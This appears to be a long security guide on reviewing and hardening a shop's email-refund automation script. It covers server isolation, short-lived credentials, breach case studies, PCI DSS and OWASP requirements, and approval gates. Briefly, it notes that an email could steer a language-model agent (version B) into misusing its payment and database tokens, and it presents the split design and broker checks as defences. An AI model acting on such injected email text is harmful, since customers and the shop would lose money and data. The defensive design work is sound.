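The shop moves version A to a managed server that permits only the connections in the table. The employee no longer logs in to the machine that runs her script. She edits the code on her laptop, a colleague reviews each change, and the company's deployment system installs it. If malware on her laptop alters the code, the colleague may notice. The server's administrator works from a device he doesn't use for email or browsing.

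But the server now reads external email, which the NCSC tells administrators to keep away from trusted machines. The shop can reduce this risk by splitting the script in two and running each part on its own small virtual machine with its own egress list.

The reading part holds only the mailbox token. It takes the order number and the sender's address from each email and passes them to the paying part, which holds the tokens for the customer database and the payment system. The paying part checks that the address matches the order and that the warehouse has booked the return. It then sends back one of three answers: refunded, not yet returned, or pass to a person. The reading part, which handles text from strangers, never receives customer records, and the paying part has no connection to the mail provider.

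The next table shows what an intruder could reach in each case. The rows for after the move assume the threat model's limits are in place, so the payment system allows at most 5,000 euros a day and the database at most 500 lookups.

| What the intruder controls | Refunds | Customer data | Other systems | Ways to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, before the move | Any that the payment token permits | All 40,000 records | The employee's files, sessions and network access | Any internet address |
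| Laptop, after the move | None with the program's token | Records that the employee can open with her own login | The employee's files, sessions and network access | Any internet address |
| Server with the undivided script | Up to 5,000 euros a day | Up to 500 records a day, and the mailbox | The log server | Mostly the shop's own mailbox |
| Reading part only | Only for returns that the warehouse has booked | The mailbox | The paying part, which gives three fixed answers | The shop's own mailbox |
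| Paying part only | Up to 5,000 euros a day | Up to 500 records a day | The log server | Payment descriptions, or replies to the reading part |

The move does not make the employee's own files and sessions any safer, so her laptop still needs its usual protection. An intruder who can read the support mailbox could also reset the passwords for any other company accounts that staff have registered under its address.

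Splitting the script means maintaining two machines instead of one. A reviewer could reasonably accept the whole script on one server for version A, but has a stronger reason to insist on the split for version B, because an email can influence what its model does.

Before the new version goes live, the administrator should try to open an ordinary website from each machine and confirm the filter blocks it. The employee then deletes the program and its settings file from her laptop, and the team replaces the three tokens again. If she leaves the old copy running with working tokens, the shop may refund some customers twice.

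## Giving the automation its own identity and short-lived credentials

Version A now runs in two parts on the shop's managed server, and strangers can't connect to either. But the program still uses three tokens that never expire. If an intruder gets in anyway, those tokens largely determine how much they can do and for how long.

### Why a stolen token does so much damage

The payment system accepts refund requests from anyone who holds a valid token, which is why security specialists call it a bearer token.

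Requests made with a stolen token look like the program's own in the logs. Monitoring can catch some of them, but a short-lived token is better protection because it is of little use to a thief.

ASD's ACSC and its partners write that attackers can steal agents' keys when the keys are static, shared among several agents or poorly protected. The support team's keys were static and poorly protected, because it stored permanent tokens in a settings file.

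Some teams avoid tokens by letting a program log in as an employee, which is usually worse. The program can then do everything she can, and the logs record its actions under her name, so she could blame it for a refund she sent to a friend. The company can't cut the program off without locking her out too, and the program stops working when she changes her password or leaves. If her login requires a code from a phone, someone has to turn that check off or save a logged-in session for the program, and a saved session is itself a bearer token.

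### Uber, 2022: an administrator's credentials in a script

In September 2022 an attacker logged in to Uber's internal systems using a contractor's account. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought the password on the dark web after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. Uber also required the contractor to approve each login, so the attacker kept trying until the contractor accepted one request.

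A contractor's account should not give an attacker access to a company's cloud systems. According to KPMG (2022), the attacker who breached Uber found scripts on an internal network share that contained a privileged administrator's credentials. Screenshots of Uber's Amazon and Google cloud accounts, login service and security monitoring then appeared online. Uber doesn't mention a script and reports only that the attacker accessed several other employees' accounts and gained higher permissions through them. The scripts are therefore a likely but unconfirmed explanation of how the attacker reached those systems.

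Uber found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems behind its apps or the databases with card numbers and trip histories. The attacker did download internal messages and some invoice information. Uber had to replace the keys to many internal services and temporarily stop all changes to its code.

A login step that nobody can approve by mistake would have kept this attacker out, but an employee who opened the same folder could still have read the credential in the script. If the script had instead requested a short-lived credential from a separate service that issues it only to the script's own account, anyone reading the file would have learned where the credential came from but not the credential itself.

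### Salesloft Drift, 2025: one vendor with hundreds of customers' tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, an online service where they keep customer records, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker used stolen tokens to export data from numerous companies between August 8 and 18, 2025. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

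Salesloft, which owns Drift, traces the intrusion into its systems to March in its *Trust Center*. The attacker used Salesloft's access tokens for GitHub, a code hosting service, to download code and collect secrets, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker accessed the GitHub account or why the customers' tokens were in the cloud environment.

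The attacker also searched the exported data for more secrets. Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift, found 104 of its own access tokens in text stolen from a support system, where customers sometimes paste keys when asking for help. It saw no suspicious use of the tokens but replaced them all.

Cloudflare's timeline is useful for judging which controls would have helped. The attacker first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on August 12 and spent several days studying it. On August 17, the attacker copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20, and Cloudflare heard about the theft on August 23.

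Access tokens that expired after an hour would not have stopped a copy that took three minutes. The Hacker News reports that the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens. A program uses a refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires, so anyone who holds a refresh token can keep renewing access.

Narrower permissions would have helped more. A chat agent that opens a support case probably doesn't need to read all the old ones. The same theft included tokens for Drift's email connection, but these worked only for mailboxes whose owners had specifically connected them. Larsen and colleagues report that the attacker got into a very small number of accounts and could not reach any others at the same companies.

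Accepting the tokens only from known IP addresses would also have helped. Salesloft told customers that all genuine Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses. The attacker connected from elsewhere, so this restriction would have blocked him, at least until he found a way to send requests from inside Drift's own systems. Cloudflare now recommends both measures.

### Shai-Hulud, 2025: secrets on developers' machines

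Developers download reusable pieces of JavaScript code, called packages, from a public registry named npm. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected more than 500 packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the worm searched each infected machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, sent them to the attacker and posted them publicly. It then logged in to npm as the developer whose credentials it had stolen and published infected versions of other packages. GitHub traced the outbreak to a single package maintainer's account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after ‘Shai-Hulud’ supply chain compromise*.

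A second wave followed later that year. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) reports that the security company Wiz found that over 60 percent of the stolen npm tokens still worked in early December.

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed the data that the second wave had collected from 6,943 machines. It found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Xcitium's title gives a much higher figure, 400,000, probably in part because the same secret turns up repeatedly. GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences in all. Each working secret was in about eight places on the same machine, so a developer who deletes only the copy she remembers may leave seven others.

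Most of these machines (59 percent) were build systems rather than personal computers. Build systems test and publish software automatically. Like the support program, they run unattended and need credentials.

If the stolen npm tokens had been short-lived, they would have been useless by December. Short lifetimes would have done less to slow the worm itself, which used each token soon after stealing it. To stop the worm from spreading this way, developers have to avoid storing publishing tokens on their machines or confirm each release with a second login step. CISA advised developers to replace all their credentials and use phishing-resistant login methods.

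### How many secrets leak, and how long they work

GitGuardian scans public code on GitHub for secrets. It found 28.65 million new ones in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Public commits, or saved code changes, rose 42.7 percent over the same period, so secrets per commit fell slightly. The total grew mainly because people published more code.

Many leaked secrets also keep working for years, which is more worrying. Of the credentials that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64 percent still worked when it retested them in January 2026, down from nearly 70 percent a year earlier. One heading in the report wrongly applies the 64 percent to all secrets leaked in 2022, many of which had already stopped working when GitGuardian first tested them.

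Owners leave leaked secrets active partly because replacing one can break whatever depends on it. After GitGuardian and Google studied leaked private keys, GitGuardian warned 600 organisations directly, and fewer than 10 percent responded.

GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. In 28 percent of internal incidents, the secret appeared only outside code, in places such as chat messages, tickets and shared documents. The support team should therefore search its chat history for the three tokens too, in case the employee sent them to a colleague who was covering for her.

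MCP servers, which connect AI agents to other services, have created another place where secrets leak. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for these servers, and 2,117 of those secrets worked. Some official set-up guides tell users to put their keys in these files.

GitGuardian sells products for finding and managing such secrets, so it benefits if companies consider the problem large. Academic research gives some support to its account of the scale. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) found secrets in more than 100,000 public GitHub repositories and thousands of new secrets every day. But the study predates the credentials that GitGuardian retested, so the 64 percent figure still rests on the company's own measurements.

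### Replacing the three tokens

The shop starts by giving each part of the program its own accounts. The reading part gets one for the support mailbox, and the paying part gets one for the customer database and one for the payment system. No person or other program uses these accounts. If a suspicious refund appears under the paying part's account, the team knows which program to stop and can stop it without disrupting anyone's work.

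Next, an administrator removes every permission that the accounts don't need. The payment account can issue refunds but can't send money to new recipients or change the shop's bank details. The database account can look up one order at a time. If the services allow it, the administrator also makes each account work only from the server's address. Excess permissions matter most where many customers depend on one system. GitGuardian found that a flaw in Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers, exposed a token with too many permissions. Anyone who took that token could have run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers.

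The secrets then move from the settings file to a secrets manager, a separate service that stores them encrypted, gives each one only to approved accounts and logs every request. The settings file contains only the name of each secret.

The program still has to prove to the secrets manager that it is the approved program. If it does this with a password stored on its own disk, a thief can steal that password instead. A better method is for the hosting platform, which started the program, to sign a short statement identifying the program and the machine it runs on. The secrets manager checks the signature before releasing the secret. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for this kind of proof.

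Better still, the program holds no lasting secret. When an email arrives, the program requests a token that works only for that customer and expires after an hour. Large cloud platforms can issue short-lived tokens, but a payment provider may offer only a permanent key. The shop can then add a broker, a small service that keeps the permanent key and forwards only the requests the shop allows. The broker becomes the most valuable target in the system, so it needs its own machine and should never handle the text of an email.

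Any secret that can't expire must be replaced regularly, which is called rotation. To avoid an interruption, the administrator creates a second token, switches the program to it, checks that refunds still work and only then revokes the first. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began rotating the secrets of its connected services weekly. On that schedule, a token stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. Rotation doesn't stop an intruder who is still on the server, because they can read the new token too.

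### Why the shop should practise revoking tokens

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) shows how an experienced company can miss a leaked credential. On May 11, 2026, malicious code from TanStack, a popular family of npm packages, ran on Grafana Labs' build machines and leaked credentials. The company believed it had replaced them all, but it had missed one. Three days later an attacker used it to start copying all the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs refused to pay and found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

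After confirming the break-in on May 16, the company took about two hours to replace or suspend all the credentials it knew were affected, and nearly 30 hours to confirm that it had done the same for every credential the attacker might have reached. It has since introduced a token broker that issues short-lived credentials with narrow permissions.

The shop has three tokens rather than hundreds, so a rehearsal is cheap. On a quiet morning:

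1. The administrator revokes all three tokens without warning the employee who maintains the script.
2. The employee restores the service from the written instructions, and someone times her.
3. The administrator tries each old token and confirms that the service rejects it.
4. The team asks whether anything else stopped working, since that would reveal another program using the same token.

The team will hardly hesitate to revoke the tokens during a real incident if they know the restart takes 20 minutes, but if nobody knows how long it takes, they may wait for proof of theft while the thief keeps using the tokens.

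Deleting a file or closing a public page does not revoke the secrets it contained. GitGuardian found that some software registries went offline within weeks of its scan, but some of the credentials they had exposed still worked.

### What the rules require

Requirement 8.6 of PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment card industry's security standard, covers accounts that belong to programs and has been mandatory since March 31, 2025. The OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10, a list of risks from a software security non-profit, covers more of the procedure but binds only companies that adopt it.

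| Step | PCI DSS requirement 8.6 | OWASP risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | People may log in with a program's account only in exceptional cases, with approval and a record of who did what (8.6.1) | Several programs share an identity, or people use a program's identity |
| Narrow permissions | Not covered in 8.6 | An identity has too many privileges |
| Secrets manager | No passwords in scripts, configuration files or custom code (8.6.2) | Secrets leak |
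| Short-lived tokens | Not covered in 8.6 | Secrets live too long |
| Rotation | Regular password changes, as often as the company's own risk analysis calls for (8.6.3) | Secrets live too long |
| Revocation | A password change whenever someone suspects a compromise (8.6.3) | A company fails to remove identities it no longer needs |

A reviewer should be careful when citing 8.6.2, because it covers passwords for accounts that a person could also use to log in. The support team could fairly reply that nobody can log in with its payment token. The standard also applies only to systems that handle card data or could affect its security, and an outside payment provider may hold all the shop's card data. The NIST rule against static passwords and keys in scripts fits better, if the company has adopted that catalogue.

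GitGuardian bases its checks on the OWASP list. Among customers whose secrets it tracked, 60.4 percent of the problems it flagged were secrets older than their intended lifetime.

### Why permissions and lifetime both matter

Suppose a thief copies everything on the program's server once, then leaves. The table compares how many of the shop's 40,000 customer records he can read under four arrangements, before applying the threat model's daily limits.

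| Each token covers | Never expires | Expires after one hour |
|---|---|---|
| All customers | 40,000 records, until someone revokes the token | 40,000 records, if he copies them within the hour |
| The customer in one open ticket | Up to 4,200 records, if the server has kept two weeks of tokens | About 13 records |

The top right cell resembles the Drift case. An hour is plenty of time to copy 8 megabytes of records. In the bottom left cell, each token is almost worthless by itself, but the program collects 300 a day, or 4,200 over 14 days.

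With both limits, the thief gets only the tokens that are less than an hour old. If 300 emails arrive evenly over 24 hours, the thief gets 12.5 tokens on average, which expose about 0.03 percent of the customer records. If all the emails arrive within a ten-hour working day, the number rises to 30. The program can reduce it further by giving up each token as soon as it has answered the email, which takes seconds in version A.

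With the threat model's limit of 500 lookups a day, a thief with the permanent database token could read 7,000 records in two weeks. That is better than the worst case, but still more than 500 times as many as 13. A reviewer could reasonably approve version A with separate accounts, a secrets manager and the daily limits, and ask for tokens limited to one ticket as the next improvement. The administrator can set up the first three fairly quickly, but someone has to write and maintain the broker.

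### When the intruder controls the program

These figures apply only if the thief leaves. If he stays and takes control of the part that makes payments, he can request new tokens instead of stealing one. A secrets manager can't help, because it checks that requests come from the approved program, and his do.

The attack that reached Grafana Labs began at TanStack. Its *Postmortem* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes, without stealing a permanent npm token. TanStack's build system followed good practice by using short-lived tokens for publishing, but any code running inside it could obtain one, and the attacker got his own code to run there. The official publishing step never ran, because the tests before it had failed. Outside researchers raised the alarm about 20 minutes after the malicious versions appeared.

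As a remedy, TanStack is considering either having a person review each release or checking that a release came from the expected build step. Both options rely on something outside the program that asked for the token.

The shop's broker can work in a similar way. Before it issues a token for a customer, it checks the mail system for an open ticket from that customer instead of relying on the program's claim that there is one. It allows a refund only after checking the warehouse's record of the return, and it sends the money only to the card that paid for the order. An intruder in the part of the program that pays refunds could then read the records of customers as they write in, about 4,200 over two weeks, but could issue only refunds the shop already owed.

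The attacker might try to open more tickets by sending emails under other customers' names, so the limit of 500 lookups a day is still needed. The broker's checks also help in version B, where a misleading email could cause the language model to misuse its tokens without any break-in, a problem known as the confused deputy.

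## Running the review and reaching a decision

The support team has moved version A off the laptop, closed its public address and given it its own accounts. But nobody with the authority to approve the program has done so. Reviewers reach that decision through gates, which are points where a program must meet stated conditions before it can proceed.

### Seven gates

| Gate | Who decides | Evidence for version A |
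|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake form | Security reviewer | The six fields of the inventory entry, which the head of support has confirmed |
| 2. Risk tier | Security reviewer | What the program's accounts can pay, read and change |
| 3. Design review | Security reviewer, with the administrators of the mailbox, customer database and payment system | The data flow, the threat table and the list of allowed destinations |
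| 4. Security testing | Someone who did not build the program | Attempts to refund 201 euros, make a 501st customer lookup, open an ordinary website and use an old token |
| 5. Authorisation | Operations director | The reviewer's recommendation, the test results and a dated list of unfixed faults |
| 6. Change approval | A colleague of whoever wrote the change | The changed code and the results of automated tests |
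| 7. Re-review | Everyone from gates 3 to 5 | What has changed, whether the team met its conditions, and repeated tests |

The reviewer sets the risk tier early because it determines how thorough the later gates are. Testing comes before authorisation so that the operations director doesn't have to rely on the employee's beliefs about the payment system. If the refund of 201 euros goes through, the program returns to design review.

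The shop uses three tiers:

- Low: the program is simple and harmless enough for a one-page threat model. It can skip the design review if it follows a design the reviewer has already approved.
- Medium: the program can change a system that other teams depend on, or read personal data about a few hundred people. The reviewer reads the threat model and asks for a test of the most important control.
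- High: the program can pay out money, read thousands of customer records or change other programs' access. It goes through every gate in full.

The script that copies orders at night is in the low tier, and version A is in the high tier. The reviewer should check the permissions of the program's accounts before choosing a tier, because an applicant in a hurry has a reason to describe a program as harmless.

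Reviewing programs by tier saves a lot of staff time. Suppose a company finds 200 unlisted programs and a full review takes ten hours. Reviewing them all in full would take 2,000 hours. If 150 are low-tier and need half an hour each, 40 are medium-tier and need three hours each, and ten need the full review, the total is 295 hours.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

US federal agencies follow NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). In its Authorize step, a senior official decides whether a system's remaining risk is acceptable. At CMS, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, that official is the chief information officer, and the stated purpose of the step is accountability.

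The study guide *RMF Authorize* (2023) divides the step into five tasks. Staff assemble a package of evidence, then the official analyses the risk, chooses a response, makes the decision and reports it. The package contains the security and privacy plans, the assessment reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known faults and when someone will fix them. According to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-37*, the official can accept, avoid, mitigate, share or transfer a risk. The shop could avoid the risk of false refunds by taking away the payment token, or mitigate it with a daily limit.

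Organisations can change the order of many tasks. But the last step before a system goes into operation is always for the official to explicitly accept the risk, according to a draft of the framework's previous edition, reposted as OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Chapter 3*.

The official cannot own the system, according to *800-137*, a set of online notes on the framework. At the shop, the head of support owns the program and has already agreed to a possible loss of 5,000 euros a day. His agreement is useful evidence, but his team gains the most from the program, while a leak of customer records would hurt the whole company. The operations director should therefore make the decision and sign it. The reviewer only makes a recommendation, and if the director overrules it, the record should include both their reasons.

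Many companies use a committee instead. FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's financial regulator, describes how financial firms send major changes to a change advisory board. People at the firms told the regulator that boards need members who can check both the technical and the business side. A board can draw on more knowledge than one official, but after a loss each member can blame the others. The shop can consult the specialists at the design review and still require one person to sign the approval.

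### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The controls that the tier requires work, and the authorising person accepts what remains | The script that copies orders at night |
| Approve with conditions | The program has faults, but other controls limit the damage while the team fixes them | Version A on the managed server |
| Time-limited exception | The program breaks a company rule, and stopping it now would cost more than running it under temporary limits | Version A while the review is under way |
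| Reject | The possible loss has no known ceiling, nobody can stop the program, or nobody will own it | The original program on the laptop |

A condition requires the team to fix something, whereas an exception suspends a rule until a set date. The shop's rules require authorisation before a system starts answering customers, but version A was already answering them when the review began, so the shop needed an exception. The operations director signed a 14-day exception after the payment administrator switched on the daily refund limit.

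Exceptions easily become permanent if someone can renew them by clicking a button. Each renewal should require a new signature and an explanation of what has changed since the last one. If ten teams ask for the same exception, the company should probably change the rule or provide a tool that lets them follow it.

To decide whether a fault should end the review or become a condition, the reviewer can ask what would happen if the team never fixed it. If the answer is a limited loss that the director is willing to accept until the deadline, the fault can become a condition. These faults end the review, at least until the team has fixed them:

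- Nobody with authority over the program will own it.
- Nobody knows how to revoke its tokens.
- Only the program itself enforces the refund limit.
- Strangers can reach the interface through which people control it.

Reviewers can grant conditional approval despite faults such as a token that never expires but works only within daily limits, missing restart instructions, or a log that nobody checks at weekends.

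The original program would have failed the review on the refund limit alone, because nobody knew whether the payment system enforced it. The team could find out in an afternoon, so a rejection does not have to last long.

### Do approvals make changes safer?

Many software developers think formal approval delays their work without making it safer, and they can cite research by DORA, a Google Cloud group that studies how organisations build and run software. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people. Respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest of four performance groups if their organisation required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes.

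DORA formed the groups from four measures: how often an organisation releases changes, how long changes take to reach users, how often they cause failures, and how quickly staff restore service. In the lowest group, changes typically took between one and six months to reach users, and 46 to 60 percent of them caused a failure that needed fixing. In the top group, changes took less than a day, and at most 15 percent caused such a failure.

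DORA found no evidence that formal approval reduced the failure rate. Its data supported the idea that slow approval leads teams to save up changes for larger, riskier releases. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim also found no link between outside approval and the failure rate. Because outside approval also slowed delivery, they called it "worse than having no change approval process at all".

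DORA recruited people for its 2019 survey through email lists and social media and asked them to invite others, so the sample probably favours organisations that already liked DORA's methods. Only 1 percent of respondents, about ten people, worked in information security.

The survey was also taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether approval boards cause poor performance. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, which could produce the same pattern. Two of the four measures are of speed, so a board that meets once a month can push an organisation into a lower group even if none of its changes fail. However, the speed measures don't explain why formal approval wasn't associated with a lower failure rate.

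The failure rate is an incomplete measure for a security reviewer because it counts only changes that disrupt a service and need fixing. A change that let strangers read 40,000 customer records without disrupting the service could count as a success. The research also covers changes to software, which is the sixth gate, and provides little evidence on whether a company should let a new program pay out money at all.

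The British regulator's review drew on records of more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected none all year. Of nearly 68,000 major changes, 3.8 percent caused an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes.

The FCA reasonably questions whether the boards are an effective check. However, major changes are riskier to begin with, and a board may approve nearly everything because teams fix the obvious problems before the meeting. Only 1.5 percent of emergency changes, for which firms shorten some checks, caused incidents. That figure may also be misleading, since an incident was often already open when the firm made the change.

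Neither source is good evidence for having no process. In the regulator's data, firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents, as did firms that released small changes often. In DORA's survey, people who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group.

### Longer queues and unapproved tools

Newer research from DORA mostly concerns the growing volume of changes. Google Cloud (2025) reports that using AI in software development is still associated with less stable delivery. It attributes this to AI speeding up development, with the extra changes causing problems where automated tests and other controls are weak. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), a guide to calculating the return on AI spending, warns that code written with AI can pile up waiting for manual security reviews,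 but it has no new measurements of approval boards.

AI-assisted development more than doubled monthly code changes at Spotify, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In response, Spotify changed how it tests software, monitors it, and reverses faulty changes.

A small review team can quickly fall behind. Suppose it can review ten changes a week and receives eight. If AI doubles the number it receives to 16, the queue grows by six a week. After ten weeks the queue holds 60 changes, and a new one waits six weeks.

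Waiting for the review can take far more staff time than the review itself. The review takes ten hours, less than half of what version A can save in a day. But if the support team had to answer customers by hand during a six-week wait, it would spend up to 750 hours on email.

Critics also worry that slow reviews drive employees to unapproved tools. This is plausible, and the NCSC's guidance on shadow IT lists slow request processes as one cause, but there is little evidence on the size of the effect. DORA's 2026 guide cites research from MIT's NANDA project, which found that employees turn to unauthorised AI applications when their company's tools fail to help them. This suggests that better tools would reduce unapproved use, but it doesn't show how much difference a faster review would make.

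### A faster route for routine changes

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that a colleague review each change while automated tests look for faults, with additional scrutiny only for changes that the organisation identifies as high-risk. The colleague's review still satisfies a common regulatory rule that someone other than the author must approve a change. The British regulator's review also favoured automating the approval of smaller operational changes, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *FCA Publishes Report on Implementing Technology Change* (2021).

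A colleague can notice that a change would skip the return check, but she can't accept a larger loss on the company's behalf. The shop therefore uses the operations director's decision to set the limits for routine changes:

| Change to version A | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| New wording in a reply | A colleague |
| Support for a new format of order number | A colleague, after the automated tests pass |
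| An urgent security update | The server's administrator, who tells the reviewer afterwards |
| A higher refund limit, another token or a new outside address | The operations director, after another design review and new tests |

Low-tier programs can get through review even faster if the shop approves a design once and lets several teams use it. NIST's framework has a similar idea called a common control, a protection that many systems inherit from one provider. The shop could approve its managed server together with the outbound filter, secrets manager and log server. A team running a small script there would then need only an owner, an inventory entry and the one-page threat model. The shared server needs a full review, because a flaw in it would affect every program that uses it.

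The shop should also follow DORA's suggestion to record how long teams wait and what share of changes need outside approval, broken down by risk. A reasonable target might be two working days for a low-tier program and ten for a high-tier one. If waits get longer and the next inventory search finds more unlisted programs, the reviewer has some local evidence that people are avoiding him.

### The decision on version A

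In the security tests, the payment system refused the refund of 201 euros, the customer database refused the 501st lookup, the filter blocked an ordinary website and the services rejected the old tokens. Three faults remained:

- The database token can still open any customer's record and never expires.
- Nobody has practised revoking the tokens.
- Staff compare refunds with the program's log only on working days.

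The refund limit of 5,000 euros resets at midnight, so if nobody checks over the weekend, an intruder who starts on Friday afternoon could take 20,000 euros by early Monday. With a check every morning, the most he could take before someone notices is 10,000 euros. Staff should also check refunds against the warehouse's record of returns, because an intruder in the part of the program that pays refunds could add false entries to its log.

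The lookup limit is also too loose, because it triggers an alert at 500 lookups a day when the program needs only about 300. An intruder could read about 200 extra records a day without triggering the alert, or about 18,000 over 90 days. A check each morning that compares the database's own count of lookups with the number of emails would reveal this. The intruder could then read at most 1,000 records before the check, by using up the limit on two successive days.

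The director must weigh these losses against the work the program saves. At 20 euros an hour, the 25 hours of work saved each day are worth 500 euros, so a theft of 10,000 euros would cancel out up to 20 days of savings. The savings don't compensate customers whose records leak, so there is good reason to set a deadline for replacing the database token. With the morning checks in place, approval with conditions is the right decision.

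| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | Version A, the fixed script, in two parts on the managed server |
| Decision | Approved with conditions |
| Owner | Head of support |
| Authorised by | Operations director (name, signature and date) |
| Permitted use | Answer customer email and refund returns that the warehouse has booked, up to 200 euros each and 5,000 euros a day, with at most 500 customer lookups a day |
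| Evidence | Data flow, threat table, results of the four tests and the reviewer's recommendation |
| Accepted risk | A loss of up to 10,000 euros and 1,000 customer records before the morning check |
| Not covered | Version B, which needs its own review |
| Expiry date | 90 days after the signature |
| Earlier re-review | After a suspected break-in, or before the program gets a higher limit, another token, a new machine or a new outside address |

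The director attaches four conditions:

1. From the first day, the support team checks refunds against returns, and lookups against emails, every morning including weekends.
2. Within seven days, the administrator starts replacing all three tokens weekly.
3. Within 14 days, the team practises revoking the tokens and records how long the restart takes.
4. Within 60 days, the administrator introduces a broker that issues short-lived database tokens, each for a single customer with an open ticket.

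If the team misses a deadline, the administrator suspends the payment token until the director signs off on a new deadline. In the meantime, the program can still answer email, but staff issue the refunds by hand. Issuing 40 refunds a day would take up much of somebody's morning, so the team has a good reason to ask for more time before the deadline passes.

The re-review should start about two weeks before the 90 days are up, so the program doesn't have to stop while people look for the paperwork. If the operations director leaves the company before then, her successor has to read the record and sign it.

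## Enforcing the decision and watching what runs

The operations director approved version A, the fixed script, but not version B, the AI agent. The decision alone doesn't stop the employee from starting version B on her laptop that evening. She needs only the code, an account with a language model provider, and tokens for the mailbox, customer database and payment system. She built the original program without asking anyone, and a written rejection would not have changed what her laptop could run or which tokens the payment system accepted. A colleague who joins six months later may have the same idea without having heard of the decision.

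### Letting only approved programs start

Application allowlisting lets a computer run only approved programs. It blocks a new script until someone approves it, whereas a list of forbidden programs would miss the script.

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, publishes the *Essential Eight maturity model*. It specifies eight protective measures, including allowlisting, at three levels of strictness.

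| Level | Where the allowlist applies | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| One | Workstations, in user profiles and temporary folders | The list covers scripts and installers as well as ordinary programs |
| Two | Also internet-facing servers, and all other folders | Staff check the rules every year and keep central, protected logs of what the list allowed and blocked |
| Three | Also servers that do not face the internet | The list covers drivers, the software that operates hardware |

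Level one should have stopped the original program if its script was in the employee's own folders. Version A's new server accepts no connections from outside, so only level three covers it. ASD's *Application control* says Australian government organisations subject to the country's protective security policy must reach level two, which they could do without an allowlist on a server like the shop's.

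An allowlist can identify a program by a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, by its publisher's certificate, or by its folder. ASD accepts all three methods if companies implement them properly, but it does not accept file names, which anyone can change. For version A, the folder is the practical choice because the fingerprint changes with every edit and the employee has no publisher's certificate. The folder rule works only if the deployment system alone can write to that folder.

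Allowlisting's main weakness is that people can misuse approved programs. ASD warns that attackers use Microsoft tools that most allowlists permit by default, and recommends blocking the riskiest ones. Programming languages cause a similar problem. The Windows tool AppLocker checks PowerShell and batch scripts but not Python scripts, so a company that approves Python for a laptop in effect approves any script the employee writes in it. An approved program may also have a security flaw, which CERT NZ's *Enable application control* calls an easy path for an attacker.

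Some AI tools never start a new program. The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026), which promotes a Bitdefender product for finding such tools, gives the examples of a chat assistant in a browser tab and a coding assistant inside an editor. An allowlist that permits the browser won't block a chat assistant running in one of its tabs.

CERT NZ thinks many organisations can achieve the purpose of allowlisting with modern endpoint protection, which detects and blocks malicious activity. That may be enough against malware, but it probably wouldn't stop the support team's script, which isn't malicious.

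In October 2026 ASD launched the ASD Essentials to replace the Essential Eight, and it will maintain both frameworks during the transition. It plans to retire the Essential Eight within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that the new framework describes the results a company should achieve and leaves more of the method to the company. The head of the Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age, considers this an improvement but doubts that smaller companies can find people qualified to judge the results. Small companies may therefore still find the Essential Eight easier to follow.

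### Controlling devices, apps and logins

A device management service such as Intune sends the allowlist to every enrolled laptop. It can also remove employees' administrator rights, which they could otherwise use to switch the allowlist off. ASD notes that Windows' built-in allowlisting can stop even an administrator from switching it off, but this needs suitable hardware. None of these settings apply to employees' home computers.

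The company can keep that computer out by accepting logins only from devices it manages. Microsoft recommends its Conditional Access feature for setting such conditions. The mailbox would then refuse the home computer even with the right password. However, the original program ran on a managed laptop and would have passed the check. A payment service that accepts a bearer token from any address doesn't check the device at all.

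Administrator consent covers apps that ask for access through OAuth. It sends the request to an administrator, who can see which permissions the app wants. Without it, an employee may be able to let an outside app read her mailbox by clicking a button. Microsoft advises using administrator consent for powerful permissions and watching for later changes in apps' permissions. But an employee who copies a token from the payment system's settings page never sees a consent screen, so no request reaches the administrator.

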